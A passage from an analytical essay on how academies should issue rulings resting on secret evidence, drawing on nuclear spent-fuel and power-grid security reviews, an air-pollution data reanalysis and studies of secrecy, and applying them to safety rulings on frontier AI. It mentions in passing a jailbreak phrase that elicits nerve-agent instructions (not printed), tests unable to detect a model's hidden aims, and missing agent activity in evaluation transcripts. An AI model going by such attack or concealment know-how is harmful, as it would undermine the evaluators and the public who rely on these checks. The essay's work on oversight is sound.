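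The Academies' executive officer, E. William Colglazier, told Wald that the regulator had given "an incomplete and, consequently, less than accurate description" of the classified report, but he could not show where it was wrong. Two of the peer reviewers and one of the authors agreed with him and said they could not discuss the contents either. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor who had also reviewed the study, had co-written the paper that started the controversy. He thought the committee had not gone nearly far enough in urging dry storage, and found it "peculiar" that the regulator said it had.

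Outsiders therefore had one detailed account of the report, written by the body it criticised, and assurances from people who could not give their reasons. Press coverage was not always reliable either. The Spokesman-Review's *Report challenges N-storage* said that the committee wanted the government to move fuel to casks faster. The committee explained in the National Academies' *Summary for Congress* that its task did not include recommending whether to speed up the transfer, and that such a decision would need further engineering and cost-benefit studies.

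### Agreement in two days

Several members of Congress had been pressing for publication. David Price wrote to the regulator on 17 February and Edward Markey on 29 March. Diaz (2005) told Price that the Commission had ordered another review of the Academies' text. The regulator delivered the results on 29 March, the two staffs met the next day, and they reached an agreement. The Academies published the report on 6 April.

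People disagreed about why it had taken so long. In NC WARN's *Coalition Decries Withholding of Report Damaging to Nuclear Industry* (2005), a coalition of campaigners alleged that the regulator was stalling to protect the industry's hopes of a revival. The office of New York congresswoman Nita Lowey (2005) blamed the regulator's objections for the delay. Edward J. Markey called those objections "unreasonable" in his office's *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel* (2005). In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC-NAS Reach Agreement on Spent Fuel Public Report* (2005), Diaz said the difficulty was balancing the public's right to know against the duty to protect information that terrorists could use.

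The letters do not establish the motive. In May, Diaz told Markey that the published report kept the "vast majority" of the information in the version the Academies had submitted. That could mean that the regulator objected to only a small part of the text, or that it dropped most of its objections.

The public version kept all the committee's findings and recommendations. In a note to readers, the National Research Council said that it had removed sensitive information that might help terrorists and that some findings and recommendations had been "slightly reworded", but it did not identify which. The main cuts were to the committee's attack scenarios. The Los Angeles Times' *Threat Is Seen at Nuclear Reactors* (2005) reported that the committee's chairman, Louis Lanzerotti, said the details of the scenarios, and the assumptions about what terrorists could do, were in the classified version.

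The public could still learn that the committee judged a successful attack on a pool to be difficult but possible. If the water drained away, the metal tubes around the fuel might catch fire and release large amounts of radioactive material. Operators could reduce the chance of this by rearranging the fuel to spread the heat and by installing water sprays that would survive damage to the building. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, also reported the finding on dry casks, including the condition that Diaz's letter had left out.

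The committee also listed the subjects it had not examined in depth, including how guards and plant staff would respond to an attack, how radioactivity would spread and what the proposed measures would cost. Most of the regulator's studies were unfinished, so the members had relied on presentations and conversations with experts rather than finished technical documents. Critics could therefore tell which findings to question first.

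The committee also found that secrecy was slowing repairs, because plant operators and cask makers could not see analyses of the weaknesses they were supposed to fix. The regulator agreed that sharing was vital and described its efforts to improve it, which included security clearances for three to five people at each operating reactor site. A classified ruling on an AI model could cause the same problem if the developer's engineers were not cleared to read about the flaw.

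### The power-grid report

The second case, described in the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), began with much less secrecy. The Department of Homeland Security asked the Academies how terrorists might attack the network that carries electricity from power stations to customers, and how to limit the damage. The committee, chaired by Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, met six times in 2005 and 2006 and used public sources. It was deliberately vague about some weak points so that the report would not serve as a "cookbook" for attackers. In the report's foreword, the presidents of the science and engineering academies explain what happened next.

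The committee finished its report in the autumn of 2007 and hoped to publish it by the end of the year. Its contract required a security review by the sponsor. In August 2008, after "protracted discussions", the department classified the whole report on the authority of its undersecretary for science and technology.

The committee believed that the text contained no restricted information, so the Research Council asked for the formal guidance behind the department's decision. The department did not provide it. In August 2010 the Research Council formally requested a new review, and two years later the department cleared everything except several pages, which remain available to readers with clearances. The Academies published the report on 14 November 2012.

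| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2007 to August 2008 | Nearly a year | First security review |
| August 2008 to August 2010 | Two years | The classification stood while the Research Council sought the reasons for it |
| August 2010 to August 2012 | Two years | Second security review |
| August to November 2012 | About three months | Preparation for release |

The Academies are partly responsible for the second row. They could presumably have requested a new review sooner, and the foreword does not explain why they waited two years. Without the guidance, though, they could not have known what to cut.

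Some of the report was still accurate in 2012. The committee had worried most about the largest transformers, which were still custom-built, hard to move and slow to replace. The presidents called the key findings "highly relevant" and pointed to large blackouts in the American Southwest in 2011 and in India in 2012.

Other parts needed updating. In a brief issued with the report, the Academies announced a workshop for early 2013 on what had changed since 2007. AFCEA, an association for military and security communications professionals, cited improvements in grid-management technology as one reason for a fresh look. One of the committee's 18 members, Edward Badolato, had died in 2008.

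The committee had suggested stockpiling smaller emergency transformers that crews could install quickly, and by 2012 the department was testing one with the power industry, according to the National Academies' *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012). The presidents wrote that the report had helped to focus that research, so the sponsor got some use out of the report while it was classified. But private companies own more than 90% of the American grid, and most of the people who could have acted on the other recommendations had to wait until 2012.

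### Why nine months and five years

The committee that received classified briefings published far sooner than the one that used public sources. A report that avoids secrets can still face a long review, as the embassy-illness committee also found.

The difference between the two cases is larger than it appears from the headline figures. Congress's timetable allowed six months between the two spent-fuel reports, and the committee needed some of that time to write the public one. The dispute lasted about five months, counting from the draft the committee submitted in November. The grid report was ready for publication when it entered review, so nearly all of its five years were delay.

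The documents record three differences:

- Congress had asked for a public spent-fuel report and set a date. The Academies intended to publish the grid report by the end of 2007, but their account of the contract mentions only a security review and no deadline for one.
- The nuclear regulator gave a reason for its objection and negotiated over the text. The Department of Homeland Security did not supply the basis for its decision.
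- In the spent-fuel case, the Academies sent their version to Congress, and the regulator had to answer letters from its members. The foreword to the grid report mentions no similar appeal.

Pressure from Congress may not have freed the spent-fuel report. The regulator sent its new review to the Academies on the day that Markey wrote to demand a quick resolution, but the Commission had already ordered that review. Diaz told Markey that the Commission had also sought advice from other parts of the government. Wald's article in the New York Times appeared a day later, so it cannot have prompted the review, though his questions beforehand might have helped.

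It is also unclear why the grid report was released when it was. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012), the department had just overhauled its classification rules, revising 45 of its 74 classification guides, cancelling 16, and deciding that 157 subtopics no longer needed protection. The final report on that overhaul is dated 16 July 2012, about a month before the department cleared the grid report. The overhaul may have removed the grounds for classifying the text, but neither the Federation nor the Academies claim that it did.

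Asking for classified and public versions at the start does not guarantee quick publication either. The test-ban committee prepared both together, and the security review still took about 11 months.

### What a delay does to a ruling on AI

AI models change faster than nuclear fuel pools or electrical transformers. One common measure of their ability is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated in June 2026 that this time doubles roughly every four months. A month earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure.

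If the length of task that the best models can manage doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> over a delay of *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, a nine-month delay covers 2.25 doublings, and 2<sup>2.25</sup> is about 4.8. If the committee had tested a model that could just manage an eight-hour task, then by the time its report came out the best models would be managing tasks of about 38 hours, close to a full working week.

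The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The middle column below uses the recent estimates, and the others assume slower or faster progress.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 months (the spent-fuel dispute) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 9 months (the whole gap between the spent-fuel reports) | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 8 times |
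| 11 months (the test-ban review) | 3 times | 6.7 times | 12.7 times |

A five-year delay like the grid report's would cover 15 doublings, or a factor of about 33,000. That figure is not a forecast, but a five-year-old ruling on a particular model would be mainly of historical interest.

These figures track the best model from any company, and the successor to the model under study might improve more slowly. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is hard to confirm for the newest models. The ability to complete longer tasks also does not translate directly into danger, because a model five times as capable on this measure could be safer than its predecessor if its developer had improved its training and safeguards.

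Readers may apply the ruling to the wrong model. By the time the report appears, the developer may have replaced the model the committee tested, and it could use a finding that the old model was safe to market the new one. Readers could also spend months blaming a developer for a serious flaw it has already fixed. The first page of the report should therefore state the exact version tested and the date testing ended.

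Some findings would stay accurate longer than others. A score on a cyber test might be out of date within weeks, but a finding that nobody at the company has the authority to stop a release would hold until the company changed its rules. A finding that a type of test cannot detect hidden aims would also last. A committee that expects a slow review should base more of its ruling on findings like these last two.

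Delaying a report might make it easier to publish, because a developer has less reason to protect the details of a retired model. But an attack that worked on the old model may well work on the new one, so security reviewers might still want details of attacks withheld.

### Terms to settle beforehand

The grid committee's contract gave the sponsor a review and apparently little else. An academy has the most bargaining power before it accepts the work, because the sponsor wants a study and has not yet seen an unwelcome finding.

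The contract should promise a public version, set its date, and require it to include at least every finding, the committee's confidence in each, and the methods used. Section 15 leaves open the length and date of its abbreviated version. Agencies and companies may show the committee less if they know a public account is coming. The anthrax committee's promise to publish everything it considered helped to keep it from seeing the classified files. The contract should therefore promise to publish the findings and the reasoning, but not the evidence itself.

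The security review also needs a deadline. A 60-day limit is sensible if the committee wants the length of tasks that the best models can do to grow by no more than half during the review, since that much growth takes about 2.3 months at the current rate. If a company and an agency must both clear the text, they should do so at the same time. But hurried reviewers may well black out anything they are unsure about, and no contract can make classified information public when the deadline passes.

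By day 60, the agency should therefore have to list the passages it objects to, with a reason for each. If it misses the deadline, the Academies should be free to send their version to the relevant committees of Congress, through secure channels if necessary. They did something similar in March 2005, and an agreement followed within the month. Lawmakers may leak the text or use it for partisan purposes, so the contract should name the committees in advance.

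Some disputes will need an outside arbiter. A retired judge could rule on a company's trade secrets, but no private person can overrule an agency on classified material. A 1995 presidential order created an interagency panel that can hear appeals from people who hold classified information and think its classification is wrong. The foreword to the grid report does not mention an appeal outside the department. The contract could commit both sides to using that panel, or name as arbiter a senior official from an agency with no stake in the study.

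Agencies will say that an outsider cannot judge what an enemy might infer, especially when they object that harmless facts would together reveal a secret. Officials from other agencies may also tend to side with a colleague. An arbiter that cannot release anything would still be useful if the contract let it publish the number of disputed passages and the number it thought deserved protection. An agency might hesitate to defend 50 deletions if it expected the arbiter to support only five.

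The report should list the evidence the committee saw and the evidence it requested but did not get. The spent-fuel committee's account of what it had not examined is a good start, but a ruling on AI would need more detail. The list can itself reveal secrets, since the title of an intelligence report may expose a source and a list of a company's tests may expose an unannounced product. The committee can avoid most of this by describing the evidence by type, holder, number and rough date. For example, it might write that it asked the developer for five internal reports on cyber ability from the spring and received three.

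Redaction must not alter the findings. The regulator's letter of March 2005 changed what the committee had recommended by omitting a single condition. A security reviewer could do the same by blacking out words, even though every remaining word would be the committee's. The committee, never the agency, should write any replacement wording and mark it in the text. One of the outside monitors of the peer review, with access to both versions, should then sign a public statement that the replacement has the same meaning and expresses the same confidence.

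Sometimes the finding itself is secret, as the regulator evidently thought Finding 3B was. A committee might find that a particular phrase gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. It could not print the phrase, and even a paraphrase might encourage people to look for it. The committee should then state in the report that it has withheld a finding, which of its questions the finding concerns, and whether it counts for or against safety. If the agency refuses even that, the committee should publicly leave the question open, because readers would otherwise take the remaining findings as the complete answer.

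The spent-fuel dispute suggests one more term. If the owner of the secrets comments in public on a report it has not yet cleared, the academy should be able to publish the full text of any finding that the comment quotes or describes, with a short reply. An agency may object that Congress can require it to respond, as it did in 2005, and that it should not have to choose between answering Congress and protecting information. The agency could still answer under this term, but it would have to clear the findings it discussed, which would give it a reason to describe them accurately.

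## Whether a partly secret ruling deserves belief

Readers have to decide how far to believe a ruling when almost none of them will ever see its most important evidence, even if the committee has done everything well.

### The case against

Scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments, but they know somebody could repeat theirs. That possibility encourages care and gives outsiders some reason to trust results that nobody has rechecked. According to the National Academy of Sciences' 2014 colloquium summary, *The Science of Science Communication II*, experts can police themselves only if the public understands how they know what they know.

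When evidence is secret, outside experts lose most of their ability to check a committee's conclusions. They could challenge NASA's reading of Toyota's software only because a lawsuit gave them the code. If a committee misreads a developer's training records, there may never be a lawsuit that lets outside experts see the records and find the mistake.

Secrecy also makes it hard to reach the broad consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. A field normally reaches agreement when many people examine the evidence and come to the same view for reasons they can explain. If only a committee of 15 has seen the evidence, everyone else can either trust the committee or reserve judgement. Even if thousands of scientists signed a letter supporting the committee, their signatures would show only that they trust it.

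Secrecy can also hide developers' influence on a ruling. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Researchers could measure that gap because both sets of studies were public. If developers influenced secret safety reviews in the same way, outsiders could not make that comparison.

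### The case for

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues that he can rationally believe many things without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. If Ann has investigated a question properly, and Bob has good reason to think so, Bob has good reason to believe her answer even if he could not follow her evidence. If he insisted on judging everything for himself, he would end up with cruder beliefs.

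Hardwig's best example is a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and they relied on one another much as the public relies on them.

Even a reader of a completely open ruling on AI could do little to check it herself. She would not read a thousand transcripts, and might not understand them if she did. Secrecy therefore barely reduces her own ability to check the ruling, but it prevents outsiders from reading the transcripts and pointing out mistakes.

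Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He writes that bias matters less among fellow experts, because peers can test the arguments and biased experts "will be found out". When the evidence is secret, most peers cannot test the arguments, so they have to judge the committee as laypeople do, by its interests and conduct.

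Defenders of academies reply that a sound procedure can partly replace scrutiny by peers. *Toward an Open Advisory System*, an essay critical of closed advice, offers some support for this. The National Academy of Sciences set up its Report Review Committee in 1970 after an embarrassing report on the damage that sonic booms from supersonic airliners might do, and the essay credits the new procedure with stopping some obviously biased reports.

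Committees may also have good reason to deliberate in private, because members can change their minds more easily without an audience. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* argues that reforms meant to make expert panels more transparent may be weakening their advice. But this argument applies only to the committee's discussions, which an academy can keep private while still publishing all its evidence, as it does in most studies.

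Goldman argues that laypeople need not trust experts blindly, and he lists five kinds of evidence they can use. Secrecy damages some of these much more than others.

| What a layperson can look at | What is left when the evidence is secret |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how well each side answers the other | The public reasoning and any published dissent, but not the argument over the secret material |
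| Whether other experts agree | The views of those who saw the evidence, and of outsiders who tested the public reasoning |
| Credentials, and what other experts think of these ones | Nearly everything, since the public learns who the members are |
| Interests and biases | Members' declared conflicts, but not always the influence of whoever supplied the evidence |
| Past record | Earlier rulings, where later events have shown whether they were right |

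Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the most useful of the five. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can predict a solar eclipse years ahead, but on the day everyone in the right place can see whether the astronomers were correct.

A committee that judges an AI model partly on secret evidence could include predictions in its ruling that outsiders can later check. If it finds that the model's safeguards hold, it could state how many serious breaches it expects the public to report in the first six months after release. A badly wrong prediction would give readers a reason to doubt the parts of the ruling they cannot check, though a correct one would not prove the ruling right, since the worst failures may be rare.

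### What academies show and what they hide

In *Science on Stage*, the sociologist Hilgartner (2000) treats expert advice as a kind of theatre in which advisers decide what the audience sees. He compares three National Academy of Sciences reports on diet and health (summarised in his *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*). One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the academy cancelled the third before publication.

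Academy reports usually present a single agreed view. Hilgartner argues that confidentiality helps create this impression of agreement by hiding disagreements that critics could use. The academy's published accounts of its private work describe impartial people following impersonal rules, though insiders sometimes leak a different account. In his view, an academy's procedure is partly a way of winning trust, so an official description of it is weak evidence that the procedure worked.

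If outsiders can watch an academy's meetings, members may have their sensitive conversations elsewhere, so Hilgartner does not conclude that academies should open everything. He sees the choice as one between ways of controlling information that give advisers and audiences different amounts of power.

*Science Advocacy and Scientific Due Process*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the Animal Legal Defense Fund objected to the way the Academies had chosen a committee on the care of laboratory animals. The group won a court ruling that would have forced all the Academies' committees to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Congress instead passed Section 15 of the act, which opened some of the committees' work to the public but kept their deliberations closed.

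A committee that uses secret evidence could publish the spread of its members' opinions, to show readers a little more of what happens in private. For example, it could report that 11 of its 15 members put the chance of a serious loss of control below 1%, and that the other four put it between 5% and 20%. That would reveal no secrets and would be far more informative than "the committee concluded that the risk is low". A developer might quote only the optimists, and members who expected that might adjust their estimates. But readers of a partly secret ruling have few other ways to tell how much the members disagreed.

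### Two air-pollution studies

Both sides can learn from a case in which outsiders re-examined confidential data from two American studies of whether long exposure to polluted air shortens lives. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that deaths were 26% more frequent in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a difference of 17% for fine particles.

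In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies when it set new limits on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress demanded the data. Publishing the records would have broken the researchers' promise of confidentiality to their subjects.

Harvard and the cancer society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute was a plausible choice because it typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines. Its report, the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), describes the arrangements in detail:

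- **Oversight.** The institute appointed a nine-member panel and excluded anyone who had worked on the studies. It did not automatically exclude people with known opinions. One panel member, Suresh Moolgavkar, had raised doubts in print about how the studies allowed for smoking.
- **Other interests.** A separate advisory board included another published critic, along with people from the Mobil oil company, the car workers' union and the EPA itself.
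- **The team.** Thirteen groups applied, and the panel chose one from Canadian universities, led by Daniel Krewski. It regarded recent collaboration with the original researchers as a possible conflict of interest.
- **The plan.** The institute presented the team's plan for public comment in April 1998, while the work was at an early stage.
- **The data.** The team agreed to use a dedicated, secure computing facility and to return or dispose of the records afterwards. The institute could show its peer reviewers the data that the team generated, under confidentiality agreements, but it needed the original researchers' written consent to show anyone the original records.
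- **The original researchers.** They supplied data and answered questions but took no part in the reanalysis. Their comments appear in the same volume as the results and the reviewers' commentary.

The team first checked a sample of the original records and found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included some subjects. Correcting them made no material difference. The team could not audit the air-quality data in the cancer society study, so it built its own data set from historical measurements and got essentially the same results. When it repeated the original calculations, it found an increase in deaths of 28% instead of 26% in the Six Cities Study, and 18% instead of 17% in the cancer society study.

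The team then tried different assumptions, which changed the results more. In the cancer society data, the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the analysis included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the analysis allowed for the decline in particle levels over time, but it remained statistically significant. The effect also seemed larger among people who had not finished high school. The original conclusion held up, but readers learned much more about its limits.

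This supports part of each side's case. Readers of the original papers could not have known how well the results would hold up under these tests, so checking was worthwhile. But nobody had to publish the records. A few dozen people with access were enough because they included informed critics and could try to prove the studies wrong.

An AI committee could copy most of these arrangements, but its task would be harder. The air-pollution researchers hid only their subjects' identities and personal details, which were irrelevant to the argument, so the institute could publish every method and result. In a ruling on AI, the secret may be the evidence itself, such as a successful attack or a training method. The reanalysis took more than three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to publication in July 2000. A reanalysis of tests on a frontier model would have to finish within weeks to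 be much help in deciding whether to release the model, so the committee should arrange the reanalysis before the study begins.

### A rule against data the public cannot see

The political argument continued after the reanalysis. Congress had already passed the Shelby Amendment in 1998, which opened data from federally funded research to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Issues in Science and Technology described the amendment as part of a trend of all sides fighting over the studies behind regulations, and warned that the wrong kind of scrutiny could damage the independence of American science.

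In April 2018 the EPA proposed a rule to stop relying on important studies whose data the public could not obtain to check. Supporters and opponents both linked the rule to the phrase "secret science". Its supporters had a reasonable complaint, because pollution limits cost companies a great deal, and a company that cannot examine the evidence has to trust a reanalysis by people someone else chose. The risk of having their studies excluded would also encourage researchers to find ways to share their data.

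Scientists objected that the rule would exclude good evidence because of a promise of privacy. The editors of several leading journals, including Science and Nature, argued in a 2018 joint statement that reviewers can judge studies whose data cannot be public, partly through confidential access to the data. The air-pollution reanalysis strongly supports their view. Vijay Limaye of the environmental group NRDC went further and, in the group's *Court Strikes Down Trump EPA’s Attack on Science and Health* (2021), accused polluters of backing the rule.

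The EPA published a milder final version on 6 January 2021. It required the agency to give greater weight to studies whose data on doses and their effects outsiders could obtain and check. The agency made the rule effective at once, but the law requires at least 30 days' notice for a substantive rule, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Strikes Down Trump Administration’s Censored Science Rule* explains. The fund and two other groups sued on 11 January, according to Campbell and Hutton's *Court Grants EPA’s Motion to Vacate and Remand Final Rule* (2021).

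E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* reports that the judge agreed with them about the date and expressed "significant doubt" that the EPA had issued the rule properly. The new Biden administration conceded that the agency had lacked the authority and asked the court to scrap the rule, and the court did so on 1 February. The ruling was about the agency's legal powers, so no judge decided whether regulators ought to rely on confidential data.

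Federal policy has since moved back towards openness, though less drastically. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information. It makes exceptions for national security, personal information and confidential business information, which together would cover most of the hidden evidence about frontier AI. Meanwhile, in 2025 the EPA replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's office, according to Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*.

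If a regulator or an academy applied a strict version of the 2018 rule to AI, its committee could use only public evidence, and a developer could exclude a bad test result by keeping it secret. In the air-pollution dispute, the people keeping data private were researchers whose results supported regulation, but in AI they are mostly the companies that a ruling would restrict. A better rule would let the committee use confidential evidence only if somebody independent of both the committee and the developer had re-examined it.

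### How readers react to secrecy

People sometimes give secret information too much credit. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments about American foreign policy. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, participants judged State Department and National Security Council documents to be higher in quality when the researchers presented them as secret.

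Researchers found that people tend to regard a national security decision as wiser when it rests on information labelled secret. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret*, in The New York Times, describes their materials, which were two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The government had long since released both papers, so the researchers could change only the label.

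Secret information is sometimes better, particularly when a rival is trying to conceal something, as the blog Sources and Methods (2013) notes in its summary of the research. Giving it more weight can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat the secrecy label as proof of quality when the content is the same.

The findings apply only partly to an academy report, because the participants read the papers they were judging, while readers of a ruling would know only that secret evidence existed. Committee members would be much closer to the participants' position, since they would read intelligence reports with the classification printed at the top. The bias may therefore do more harm inside the committee than among the report's readers. A staff member with security clearance could reduce it by summarising open and secret sources in the same format and marking the whole pack at the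 highest classification level. Members would then rate each summary before learning whether its source was open or secret.

Other studies suggest that the public has reservations about secrecy. Myrick's *Why So Secretive* notes that many models of international politics assume democratic publics value openness for its own sake. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports an experiment that varied the reason a government gave for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked the secrecy, but they accepted it more readily when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made agreement more likely. They accepted it less readily when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

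This is another reason for an academy to explain each gap in its report, since readers will judge the withholding of a nerve-agent recipe differently from the withholding of something embarrassing. They cannot tell the two apart from a single notice at the front saying that some material is confidential.

Unnamed officials can also be more persuasive than they deserve. *Unnamed but Reassuring (2024)* reports two survey experiments on how the public responds when anonymous officials reveal selected secrets about military action. Such statements can increase support for using force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. An AI ruling that included a line such as "officials told the committee that the threat was under control" could have a similar effect, and readers could not ask the officials how they knew.

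In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults said they would trust research findings more if the data were openly available, and 52% said the same of review by an independent committee. The small difference is encouraging for academies, but people may not predict their own reactions accurately. All these studies also tested people on their own, without opponents trying to change their minds. A real ruling on frontier AI would come out amid lawsuits, lobbying and competing experts. The effect of the word "secret" might then fade, or even reverse if people who distrust the government took it as a sign of a cover-up.

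### When other countries' academies cannot look

An American committee that has seen classified evidence cannot show it to academies in most other countries. Those academies might endorse its ruling anyway, because they respect its members. The result would look like an international consensus but rest on evidence that one country's committee had seen.

Goldman's analysis shows how little such endorsements add. Suppose one committee finds a system safe and another academy agrees. The agreement is extra evidence only if the second academy is more likely to endorse a correct finding than a mistaken one:

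P(endorses | first finding, system safe) > P(endorses | first finding, system unsafe)

If the second academy is as likely to agree with a wrong finding as with a right one, its agreement gives no further reason to believe the finding, however distinguished the academy is. This can be true even of an academy that doesn't simply defer to the first and rejects, say, one finding in five, if it is as likely to reject a right finding as a wrong one.

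Suppose a reader initially thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A committee with secret evidence finds 90% of safe systems safe, but also mistakenly finds 30% of unsafe ones safe. Its finding of safety is therefore three times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, so the reader's belief that the system is safe rises from 50% to 75%. The table shows how further support would change that belief.

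| Who finds the system safe | Reader's belief that it is safe |
|---|---|
| The first committee alone | 75% |
| The same, plus ten academies that cannot tell good findings from bad | 75% |
| The same, plus one academy that tests the published reasoning and endorses 90% of correct findings and 60% of mistaken ones | 82% |
| The same, plus one academy that sees the evidence, has the same error rates as the first committee and makes its mistakes independently | 90% |

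An academy that can read only the public version of a ruling is still worth consulting if it is prepared to disagree. It would add more by re-running the public tests than by signing a joint statement.

Earlier cooperation on nuclear weapons suggests that scientists can avoid the problem by choosing work that needs no secrets. In 1986 NRDC, an American non-profit, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. This let the scientists collect their own measurements without relying on either government's intelligence. Two decades later, the US National Academy of Sciences' arms-control committee and a group of Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear-security terms in English and Chinese. Neither project judged whether a weapons programme was safe, but each gave the two sides something to examine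 together.

Academies could do the same for AI by agreeing on what counts as an unauthorised act, then running one public test on leading models from each country. They could share company secrets more easily than classified evidence, because a developer can show its secrets to a foreign scientist who signs a confidentiality agreement, unless export controls prevent it.

For classified evidence, the American and Chinese academies might each appoint a committee to answer the same questions from its own government's files. They would have to publish their methods and compare their findings. Because each committee would be judging its own country's programme, each side might suspect the other of calling its own systems safe and its rival's dangerous. Letting each academy nominate tests for the other to run, and publishing a list of any declined, would expose some of this bias.

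If academies do issue a joint ruling, it should include a table of which academies saw which kinds of evidence. An academy that saw none could endorse the reasoning and say that it takes no position on the facts. The ruling would look less impressive, but other governments would know what they were relying on.

### Why safety needs more openness than danger

How sure a reader needs to be that a system is safe depends on the harm each possible mistake would cause. Let *L* be the harm from releasing an unsafe system and *D* the harm from holding back a safe one. A reader who wants to minimize expected harm should support release only if the probability that the system is safe exceeds *L*/(*L* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 99% if releasing an unsafe system would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

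The committee in the table raised the reader's belief to 75%, far short of 99%. Four such committees, working independently and all finding the system safe, would raise it only to 98.8%. A single committee could reach 99% if it mistakenly cleared fewer than about 1 in 110 unsafe systems, instead of 30 in 100. Openness is one of the few ways to get closer to such a rate, because outside critics can find flaws in the tests before anyone acts on the ruling. The numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the size of *L*, but a reader should accept less on trust when the possible harm is greater.

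A finding of danger is usually easier to establish in private than a finding of safety, because one successful demonstration can be enough and the committee can show it to a few sceptics. The developer holds the model, so it can normally see the demonstration too. Publishing the details might help an attacker, so the committee has a better reason to withhold them than it does for a finding of safety, where much of the evidence is a record of failed attacks.

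A finding that a model is dangerous can still be wrong or self-serving. An agency may want a larger budget, and a company that is ahead may welcome limits on its rivals. The committee should publish what the model did, under what conditions, and who saw it, but withhold the steps needed to repeat it. It should publish more once the developer has fixed the flaw.

How much of the evidence should be disclosed, and to whom, also depends on the law. Under a ban like the Statement's, a finding of danger changes little, and a finding of safety needs the stronger public case. Where companies may develop AI by default, a finding of danger could cost a company billions of dollars, so the company should be able to see and answer the evidence against it. If that evidence is classified, an independent expert with a security clearance could argue the company's side.

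### Questions to put to a ruling

A reader without any special access can put these questions to a published ruling.

1. **Which findings would remain if every secret were left out?** A report that marks where it relies on secret evidence makes this easy to answer. Findings that survive deserve the belief that readers would give any other academy report.
2. **Did an informed critic see the evidence?** The air-pollution panel included a scientist who had already questioned the studies in print. A committee whose members all agreed beforehand had less chance of finding a mistake.
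3. **Who chose what the committee saw?** METR discovered how much of the agents' activity was missing from its transcripts only by drawing its own sample.
4. **Has anyone independent repeated part of the work?** A second team that used the same records but its own methods is much more reassuring than a reviewer who read only the draft.
5. **Does each gap come with a reason?** "Withheld because it would help someone build a weapon" is a better reason than "withheld at the company's request".
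6. **Did the people who endorsed the ruling have any way to find it wrong?** If not, their number does not matter.
7. **How much did the members disagree?** In a closed study, a unanimous report with no stated probabilities may conceal a wide range of views.
8. **What could show later that the ruling was mistaken?** A ruling with checkable predictions and an expiry date gives readers something to hold the committee to.
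9. **Is it a finding of safety or of danger, and what happens if it is wrong?** A reader can reasonably act on a secret warning while waiting for more evidence, but should want far better answers to the other questions before accepting a secret assurance.
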